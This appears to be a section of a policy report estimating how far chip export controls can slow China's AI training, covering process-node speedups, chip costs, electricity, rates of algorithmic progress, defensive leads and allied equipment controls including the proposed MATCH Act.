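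Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, credits the company's processors with a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes only a factor of 2.5 to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm. The remaining factor of 400 came from other changes, such as circuits built for AI and numbers with fewer bits.

### How much faster a 3 nm chip would be

A chip spends part of its time calculating and part waiting for data from memory. It spends the rest on small jobs where delays matter more than either. *Defying Moore* estimates the gain from a newer node with a version of Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing:

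speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each r is a share of the old chip's time, limited by memory bandwidth (bw), computation (c) or latency (l), which means delay. Each s is how many times faster the new chip does that part. For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the gains are:

- Bandwidth: 1. It depends on the memory beside the processor, and a 12 nm chip can use HBM too.
- Computation: 14.5. The new chip has 6.7 times as many circuits in the same area, and they run 2.165 times as fast.
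- Latency: 2.6, the square root of 6.7, since extra circuits help only a little with delays.

With shares of 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10, meant to represent large language models, the speedup at 3 nm is 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or about 2.9. The 3 nm chip finishes its calculations so quickly that it spends three quarters of its time waiting for memory. Most of the gain comes at earlier nodes, with a speedup of 2.0 at 7 nm and 2.6 at 5 nm. Going from SMIC's current 7 nm node to 3 nm would therefore bring a speedup of only 1.45 (2.9 / 2.0).

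The formula did reasonably well in a test on real chips. It predicted how much faster Nvidia's A100 (7 nm) would run six AI tasks than the older V100 (12 nm), and its predictions were somewhat too high for five of them. For BERT, an early language model, it predicted a speedup of 2.3 times, and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. But the test used the two chips' actual specifications, so it doesn't support the figure of 14.5.

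### Changing the assumptions

The 0.64 share for computation comes from a hypothetical 3 nm chip, but the formula requires shares of time on the 12 nm chip, where computation is slower and takes up more of the total. If all three shares describe the 3 nm chip, the 12 nm chip would take 0.26 × 1 + 0.64 × 14.5 + 0.10 × 2.6 = 9.8 times as long as the 3 nm chip. Measurements on the V100, a real 12 nm chip, are a better starting point. When it trains BERT, computation takes 72 percent of the time, bandwidth 25 percent and latency 3 percent.

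| Assumption | Speedup from 12 nm to 3 nm |
|---|---|
| Shares of 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10 | 2.9 |
| Shares measured on the V100 | 3.2 |
| First row, but the 12 nm chip has half the memory bandwidth | 3.7 |
| 90% computation, 10% bandwidth | 6.2 |
| First row, but the shares describe the 3 nm chip | 9.8 |

Training a large model is probably closer to the case with 90 percent computation than to BERT. Large models multiply big tables of numbers and use each number many times after reading it once, so memory slows them less. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, also treats processing power as the usual limit in training. With 90 percent computation, the gain from moving from 7 nm to 3 nm is about 2.3, compared with 1.45 for BERT.

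However, the figure of 14.5 overstates the new node's advantage. A die with 6.7 times as many transistors, each using 43% as much power, gives off 2.9 times as much heat, so designers would have to slow it down or cool it much better. A 3 nm chip might therefore train a large model three to six times as fast as a 12 nm chip, and about twice as fast as a 7 nm one.

The comparison also assumes that every chip has the same memory bandwidth, so if it takes four 12 nm chips to replace one 3 nm chip, they need four times as much HBM. China is short of both HBM and EUV machines, so this substitution would help it less than a country that lacks only EUV machines.

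### A 12 nm chip designed for AI

The researchers behind *Defying Moore* also asked how much a better design could make up for an older node. They simulated a chip called Galileo, made of many small identical tiles. It leaves out parts of a graphics processor that AI hardly needs, such as circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, and small control cores send data to the tiles before they ask for it. One version, G7, should compete with the A100, and a larger one, G5, with the H100:

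| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |

In the simulation, G7 trained models 2.2 times as fast as the A100, averaged over a standard set of tasks, with six times the energy efficiency. G5 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and three times as efficient. G7's peak speed is hardly higher than the A100's, so it trains faster by keeping its circuits busier.

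There are reasons to doubt these results. The V100 reaches 125 trillion operations per second at 300 watts, and G7 would do nearly four times as many per watt with transistors of the same generation. Nobody has built a Galileo chip. Large training runs also leave less idle time to recover. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such runs use 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, so even perfect use would make them only 2.5 times as fast.

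G5 lost to the H100 on BERT training, the task most like training a modern language model. The H100 converts many numbers to 8 bits to save work. *Defying Moore* points out that a 12 nm chip could do that too, but Nvidia could likewise use Galileo's improvements at 3 nm. A better design helps a country with old fabs reach a given amount of compute, but it closes the gap with the leader only if the leader doesn't adopt it too.

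### What existing chips show

IFP lists the speed, maximum power and rental price of servers with eight Nvidia chips. The table converts the speeds to 16-bit arithmetic, because newer chips look much faster if their 8-bit or 4-bit speeds count:

| Chip | Node | Petaflop/s | Kilowatts | Petaflop/s per kilowatt | Rent per petaflop/s for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 1 | 3.5 | 0.29 | $3.76 |
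| A100 | 7 nm | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.38 | $4.40 |
| H200 | 4 nm | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.78 | $2.86 |
| B300 | 4 nm | 18 | 15.1 | 1.19 | $2.29 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion FLOP, and TSMC's 4 nm process is an improved version of its 5 nm one. From the V100 to the H200, energy efficiency rose by a factor of 2.7. The scaling table at the start of this section implies a 2.3-fold gain (1 / 0.43) from the change of node alone, so at equal precision the node explains most of the improvement. But the B300 is 1.5 times as efficient as the H200 on the same node, and a rival stuck on one node can hope for gains of that kind.

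Renting V100s, which date from 2017, costs only 1.6 times as much as renting B300s for the same amount of computation at 16 bits, or 3.3 times as much if the B300s work at 8 bits. The gap is this small partly because owners can't charge much for old hardware, and new V100s would cost more.

American AI companies have also trained their best models on chips that were no longer the newest. IFP found that recent chip generations were used to train such models for about four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the H100 generation. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so IFP expects the four-year average to fall.

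### Connecting weaker chips

*Defying Moore* covers single chips, but a large training run spreads its work over tens of thousands. If the chips are weaker, the run needs more of them, all constantly exchanging results, and failures become more frequent. If each chip fails once in five years on average (an invented rate), a cluster of 20,000 has a failure about every two hours, and one of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. The software has to recover each time without losing much work.

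Huawei has put a lot of effort into connecting its chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other. Nvidia's racks offer 900 gigabytes a second, but only among 72 chips, and Epoch AI puts the speed between racks at 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips, although distant ones have to share links that may get congested.

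Software has been a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a full run to work. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats that report as still untested. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, but concludes that developers can train on them at extra cost when they can't get Western ones. These problems come as much from Huawei's inexperience as from its older process node, and they should shrink with practice.

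### What the chips cost

In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated what a foundry would charge for a large chip at different nodes:

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm, so the comparison seems to hold transistor count constant rather than chip size. By 2020, moving to the newest node no longer made the same circuit cheaper, although 5 nm was new and its price could still fall. Making the circuit at 16/12 nm cost only about 40 percent more than at 5 nm.

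Even a large increase in these prices would matter little to the buyer of an AI chip. A B300 sells for roughly $40,000 and contains two large dies. If each die cost five times CSET's price for 5 nm, the two would cost about $2,400 together. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit margin make up much more of the price.

A seller's profit margin can affect a chip's performance per dollar more than a difference in process node does. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. The main reason is that Google designs the chip itself and pays little more than the cost of making it. A Chinese state company that sold chips at cost could offset some of the disadvantage of an older node in the same way.

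The performance per dollar of the average chip sold has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, though nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived. Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At that price, Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computation per dollar as the 950DT at 4-bit precision, and about 2.3 times as much at 8-bit precision. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters most when a model generates its answers.

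### How far cheap electricity helps

CSET expected energy to make older chips unaffordable. It estimated that using older AI chips would raise costs and slow work down at least tenfold. Current figures don't support this for chips a few generations old. IFP puts energy at about 10 percent of the cost of a cluster of B300s, with servers and networking making up the rest. The cost of a rival's cluster with the same computing power, relative to that one, is then

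0.9 × h + 0.1 × e × p

where h is the relative cost of hardware for a given amount of compute, e the relative energy use and p the relative price of electricity. For energy alone to raise the cost tenfold, the older chips would have to use about 90 times as much of it. The V100 uses about four times as much as the B300 at 16 bits and eight times as much if the B300 works with 8 bits.

Huawei's disadvantage is smaller than that. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared Huawei's system with Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has nearly twice the computing power but draws 4.1 times as much electricity, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. The table uses that figure, and the gap of 2.3 in computation per dollar at 8 bits:

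| Hardware cost (h) | Energy use (e) | Electricity price (p) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 2.3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

If hardware costs are equal, halving the price of electricity nearly cancels the effect of the inefficient chips. Cheaper electricity hardly helps when the hardware is expensive, because electricity is then a small part of the total cost.

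The figures for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, in November 2026 the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, its computers drew 170 megawatts, and it had cost $6.4 billion. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, or 2.5 times what a B300 server needs for the same compute, though the Huawei figure includes more of the networking. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity at full power would cost about $90 million, or 1.4 percent of the site's construction cost.

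The supply of electricity can matter more than its price. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if recent trends continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. A country with inefficient chips would need over 20 gigawatts for the same performance. China is better placed than most countries to supply that much power, since it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the United States has in total. Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of chips but not of power.

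### When progress at the frontier slows

If chips improve by a factor g each year and a rival stays L years behind, the leader's chips are g^L times as good as the rival's. The table shows how much that ratio depends on the pace:

| Yearly improvement | Leader's advantage with a 4-year lag | With an 8-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.6 times | 43 times |
| 40% | 3.8 times | 15 times |
| 20% | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
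| 10% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

The first row matches the growth in performance per chip that Pilz and colleagues found in leading supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. The second row is the yearly gain in energy efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If progress slowed to 10 percent a year, the leader's efficiency advantage over a rival that stayed four years behind would fall from 3.8 times to 1.5 times.

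Slower transistor improvement has not yet slowed the improvement of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, even though Huawei's lag in years stays about the same. If that lag is four years, yearly improvement would have risen from about 60 percent to 100 percent. Nvidia gets much of this improvement from larger packages and 4-bit arithmetic. These sources of growth will probably weaken too, because designers can't keep halving the number of bits and bigger packages need more memory and power.

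A rival's lag may also grow, since each further step with DUV machines gets harder. But a longer lag matters less when leading chips improve slowly. At 10 percent improvement a year, even a 12-year lag leaves the leader's chips only about three times as good.

Slower progress affects the two aims of control differently. It shrinks a lead measured as a ratio, because the rival's old chips stay closer to the best ones. It doesn't change when the rival gets chips equal to today's best, which happens after L years either way. If a dangerous training run needs chips better than any that exist now, slower progress delays it for both sides.

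The leader's computing power grows both because chips improve and because it uses more of them. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, a four-year lag means a 39-fold gap. In leading supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues attribute about half of the growth to the number of chips, which rose 1.6 times a year. If chips stopped improving and their number kept growing at that rate, the same lag would mean a 6.6-fold gap. A rival could then narrow the gap further by building more fabs for older nodes, if it had enough DUV machines and memory.

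## How fast the compute needed for dangerous training falls

A rival with only 12 nm or 7 nm chips can partly compensate by using more of them. Algorithmic progress also helps the rival, and if it is fast enough, a policy of denial could fail long before China has its own EUV machines.

### A model of the falling requirement

Let R₀ be the compute that dangerous training needs today, and g the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. After t years the requirement is

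R(t) = R₀ / gᵗ

If g is 3, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. Denial fails once the rival can gather more compute than R(t). If the rival's compute stays at C, this happens after

t = ln(R₀/C) / ln g

years. If the rival's compute also grows by a factor c each year, g × c takes the place of g. Suppose the rival starts with a thousandth of what it needs, an invented figure:

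| Yearly gain (g) | Years until denial fails, if the rival's compute stays fixed | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

If progress is slow, a control that stops the rival's compute from growing gains more than ten years. At g = 10, the same control gains about eight months. So the value of chip controls for denial depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well.

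### How researchers estimate g

Researchers estimate g from models that companies have already released. For each model they need a release date, a measure of capability and the training compute, which companies often keep secret. Capability is hard to track for long because models master most tests within a few years.

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Many of these trends are based on a handful of models, and Epoch AI points out that one of them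 implies a 30,000-fold reduction per year. Scher himself expected a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

The other method is to fit an equation to many models at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did so in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) and found a gain of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 22,000-fold in total. Their data cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In a later attempt, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score and assumed that

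capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Their averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k give a yearly gain of about 6. But k comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models. Using only Llama 2 gives a gain of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

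*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates a fall by a factor of about 3 a year, but in the cost of running a finished model, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That fall affects how many people could afford to use a dangerous model, but does not directly affect who could train one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for training. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho guessed that the gain was around 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. This is higher than Ho's earlier figures mainly because it includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

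### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold gain each year would compound to a million-fold gain in six years. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain so much, since the models of 2024 don't look that different from those of 2019. Better data explains part of the gain, and another part may come from improvements that save more compute the larger the training run is.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models of two designs, the LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated that the LSTM would need about 350 times as much.

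The industry made that switch once, but its measured benefit kept growing because companies kept training bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement whose benefit grows with scale, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, the two account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct. Everything else they tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total. They think a decade of progress might have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20 for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout.

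These results rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, by Epoch AI's count. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and covered methods only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Measured together, they reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. The reduction could be larger in bigger training runs, and this estimate excludes data that companies bought or generated themselves.

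| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain (g) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher) | catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | all training, in early 2026 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | mostly pre-training | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023, with growing compute | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | pre-training with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
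| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training with compute fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 1.35 |

### Which estimate fits a latecomer

The right value of g for a country without much compute depends on what everyone else is doing. If other countries keep training larger models, the latecomer can follow them, because it knows the capability is possible and can learn from published research and from the models themselves. Scher's method measures this kind of catching up. So does part of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which found that the least compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed, rather low test score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year.

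If an international agreement stops everyone from training dangerous models, the latecomer has nobody to follow and researchers everywhere are limited to smaller runs, so the low estimates in the table fit better. A reasonable guess for g seems to be 1.5 to 3 in that case, and about 5 to 20 for a rival who can follow a leader.

China today is closer to the second case. It can do more than tiny training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model. Export controls on chips don't stop Chinese researchers from reading papers, and several Chinese companies publish some of the best open models.

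Distillation is the most direct way to learn from someone else's model. The developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers of the strong one, the teacher. In an early example, the student DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. Savings are smaller for models that have to be good at many things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed several-fold, but not by enough to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

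Distilling a model doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. But small models trained this way are much less capable than the original. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scores 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8 percent.

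Distillation by itself also can't take a student model beyond its teacher, so it doesn't help developers reach a capability that no available model has. A company can make its most dangerous models much harder to distil by keeping them internal or giving only a few customers access.

In the model, distillation divides R(t) once by some factor. If the factor is 5 and g is 3, the rival gains about a year and a half. Adding this gain to Scher's rate would be a mistake, because many of the AI models used to estimate that rate had already learned from stronger ones.

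### A worked example

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose dangerous training takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a rival has 100 days and chips that each deliver 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the peak speed of Nvidia's 12 nm V100. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip performs about 1.08 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the rival needs 10²⁶ / (1.08 × 10²¹), or about 93,000 chips. Algorithmic progress then reduces that number:

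| | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 93,000 | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| After 2 years | 41,000 | 10,000 | 930 |
| After 5 years | 12,000 | 380 | 1 |
| After 10 years | 1,600 | 2 | less than 1 |

Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, which would make every figure 2.5 times as large. A rival could offset that by running the chips for 250 days.

Inspectors or intelligence agencies have some chance of finding a cluster of 12,000 old chips because it is a large installation. Nobody could reliably find 380 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room. At g = 3, preventing dangerous training by controlling chips therefore becomes very hard in about five years, while at g = 1.5 it could still work after ten.

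The smallest numbers in the table are not realistic, since memory alone rules out two chips. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights (the learned numbers) of the best open models take up about a terabyte. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding such a model takes more than 30 of them. Training takes several times more memory, because the chips also have to store information about how to adjust each weight. That suggests a minimum of a hundred or more chips, unless developers can fit the same capability into a much smaller model. They have done this repeatedly with weaker capabilities, so the minimum could fall.

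Efficiency gains probably have a limit too. Ten years at g = 3 would bring the requirement down to 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eighth of what Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for a notable model in 2023. Nobody has shown that so little computation can produce a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The most important past improvements worked best in large runs, which a rival with a few hundred chips can't do.

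Data will also run short. Patel and Han's gains came mostly from choosing better text from the same scrapes of the internet, and the gains from doing this are limited. Companies with strong models can use them to generate new training data, but a rival without such models has to get the data from someone else.

The table also leaves out the compute used for research. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with little compute, use far more for experiments than for final training runs. A rival who wants to train a dangerous model with 380 chips needs either many more chips for experiments or a training recipe that someone else has already tested.

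### Where the danger begins

The example started from 10²⁶ FLOP, but there is no agreed value for R₀. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds are criteria for extra scrutiny, not estimates of the compute at which catastrophe becomes possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed both.

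Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dangerous. Dangerous training includes training a model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, and Barnett, who works at MIRI, adds models that someone could modify to become dangerous. Barnett still treats existing models as safe enough to keep using, which puts the threshold above the largest runs so far. But AI companies report that their models speed up their own research, and someone who considers that help "substantial" could accept the same definition and conclude that the industry has already crossed the threshold.

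Different dangers probably also have different thresholds. Helping a novice make a biological weapon might take a much less capable model than escaping human control would.

Even people who agreed on the danger would struggle to express it as a number of FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same company and period, those near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a pre-training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may have to cover post-training and the running of models as well. A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it longer to think, which adds nothing to its training compute.

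Experiments can't safely locate the compute threshold for dangerous training, because the only sure way to find it is to cross it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may not notice when it becomes too late. However, a cautiously low limit also bans a lot of useful and harmless training.

Uncertainty about R₀ matters less when progress is fast. If two experts' estimates of R₀ differ by a factor of 100, their dates for when denial fails differ by 11 years at g = 1.5, but by only two years at g = 10.

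### Whether a lead leaves time for defence

Even if denial can't last, a lead might still be useful. The country with the most compute will probably reach each new capability first, and can use the time before others catch up to prepare. For example, it could have its models find and fix flaws in important software before anyone else has a model that can exploit them.

There is good evidence that having more compute gives a country a lead. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used. Countries tend to pick up better methods from each other, so one with ten times as much compute as another stays roughly ten times ahead.

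It is less clear that the lead is long enough. If the leader has K times as much compute as the rival, and both increase their compute by a factor c each year, the rival reaches each capability

ln K / ln(g × c)

years after the leader. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, algorithmic progress shortens a tenfold lead from the twenty months calculated earlier to 11 months at g = 3, and to seven or eight at g = 10.

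Reported gaps are about this size or smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best public American ones on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. Tests may understate the gap, because developers can train their models to do well on them.

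A lead protects against a given danger only if the defence is ready before the rival catches up. If the defence takes D years, the leader needs a compute advantage of (g × c)^D. With g = 3 and c = 4, the advantage must be:

| Time needed to prepare the defence | Compute advantage needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 12 times |
| 3 years | 1,728 times |

Companies can often fix software within months, so a realistic lead in compute can give them enough time. After a rival catches up, the leader can still use its larger stock of chips to run more defensive systems than the rival can run attacking ones. Biological defences take much longer, because governments would have to build vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment and improve building ventilation. No plausible lead in compute gives them enough time unless they start well before the danger appears.

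Some dangers may have no good defence. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country, and decades later it still has no reliable protection against a large nuclear attack. It relies instead on deterrence, which can work between governments but does little against terrorists or accidents. Being ahead also doesn't help much if the danger is that developers lose control of their own AI, since the leader runs that risk first.

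So a lead is a reasonable substitute for denial when defences are quick or improve with more compute, but a poor one when one successful attack or one mistake by a developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Why long restraint needs limits on research

Barnett describes an international agreement that caps the compute of training runs and puts AI chips in monitored data centres. It also restricts research, because the cap would otherwise have to fall by a factor of g every year. At g = 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁰ after ten years, which a single V100 could perform in 16 days. Enforcing that cap would mean monitoring gaming computers. Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

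Slower research would extend denial far longer than tighter chip controls would. If g, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, dropped from 3 to 1.2, denial would fail after 38 years instead of about six for the rival with a thousandth of the compute it needs. With g still at 3, cutting that rival's compute by another factor of ten would add only two years.

Barnett would restrict work that makes AI more capable in general or lets developers spread a training run over many small clusters, but not work on narrow applications. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance frontier AI, which makes them easier to monitor, and recruiting them for a secret government project might expose the project. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and governments would hesitate to open classified programmes to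 a rival's inspectors.

Mistakes would also be very hard to undo. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is widely known.

One-sided export controls include no such limits. The United States and its allies can keep their own methods secret and stop Chinese companies from using their best models, which would leave those companies less to learn from. But they can't stop Chinese researchers from making discoveries, so a real limit on research would need China's agreement.

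Chip controls might themselves slow research somewhat. If the best algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, a country without enough compute can't use them and may not notice them, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing, but adds that a long shortage might lead researchers to look for methods that suit small runs. Controls that last for decades would give them plenty of time to look.

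Automated research could push g in the other direction. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or people. In the model, progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort are above 1 both for taking over research tasks and for getting more research out of each unit of compute. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and progress accelerated in 49 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it may overestimate how fast progress would be.

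If progress accelerates, g rises from year to year, and every date calculated with a constant g is too late. Rules for human researchers would no longer be enough, because AI systems running in data centres would do much of the research. Inspectors would have to know what the chips there were running, even when no large training run was under way.

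## Whether the supplier countries can keep controls in place

A trade deal or a change of government could end the controls on chipmaking equipment long before China builds its own EUV machine. The controls depend on at least three countries, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules have never fully matched.

### What each round of controls left open

The first restriction was a licence that the Dutch government didn't renew. ASML had permission to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, and in 2019, under American pressure, the government let it lapse. Chinese fabs could still buy everything else ASML made. Each later round also left something open:

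| Date | New restriction | What remained allowed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The US denies SMIC equipment that is useful only for 10 nm and below | Equipment that also suits older nodes |
| October 2022 | The US restricts American machines, parts and staff at Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or advanced memory | Sales to older fabs, and most Dutch and Japanese machines |
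| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 categories of equipment | Licensed exports, older tools and servicing |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for newer immersion DUV machines | Older immersion machines and servicing |
| October 2023 | The US extends its rules to two older immersion models if they go to advanced fabs | The same models for other fabs |
| December 2024 | The US adds 24 types of equipment, high-bandwidth memory and 140 companies | Exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which the US exempts, and servicing by their companies |

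The Japanese list covers lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to TrendForce. The United States has not substantively updated its controls since December 2024, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes.

Governments also announced many of these rules well before applying them. The Dutch announced controls in March 2023, published the rules at the end of June, applied them in September and let ASML use existing licences until the end of the year. Chinese fabs bought what they could in the meantime, and ASML's sales to China rose from 2.9 billion euros in 2022 to 10.2 billion in 2024. In 2025 the US House committee on China found that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment in China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The controls changed which equipment Chinese fabs bought in those years but didn't reduce their total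 spending.

American lawmakers also worry that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC order machines for older fabs and then move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Suppliers have also let machines through. In 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had shipped machines to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary without licences.

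### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. It would write the existing equipment controls into law and make allies adopt equivalent ones. According to Senate Democrats, it would ban sales to China of at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures. The ban would cover the whole country, so moving a machine from one fab to another would no longer get around the controls.

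If allies didn't comply, the United States would claim authority over their companies' products, on the grounds that these contain American parts or rely on American technology. A House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt.

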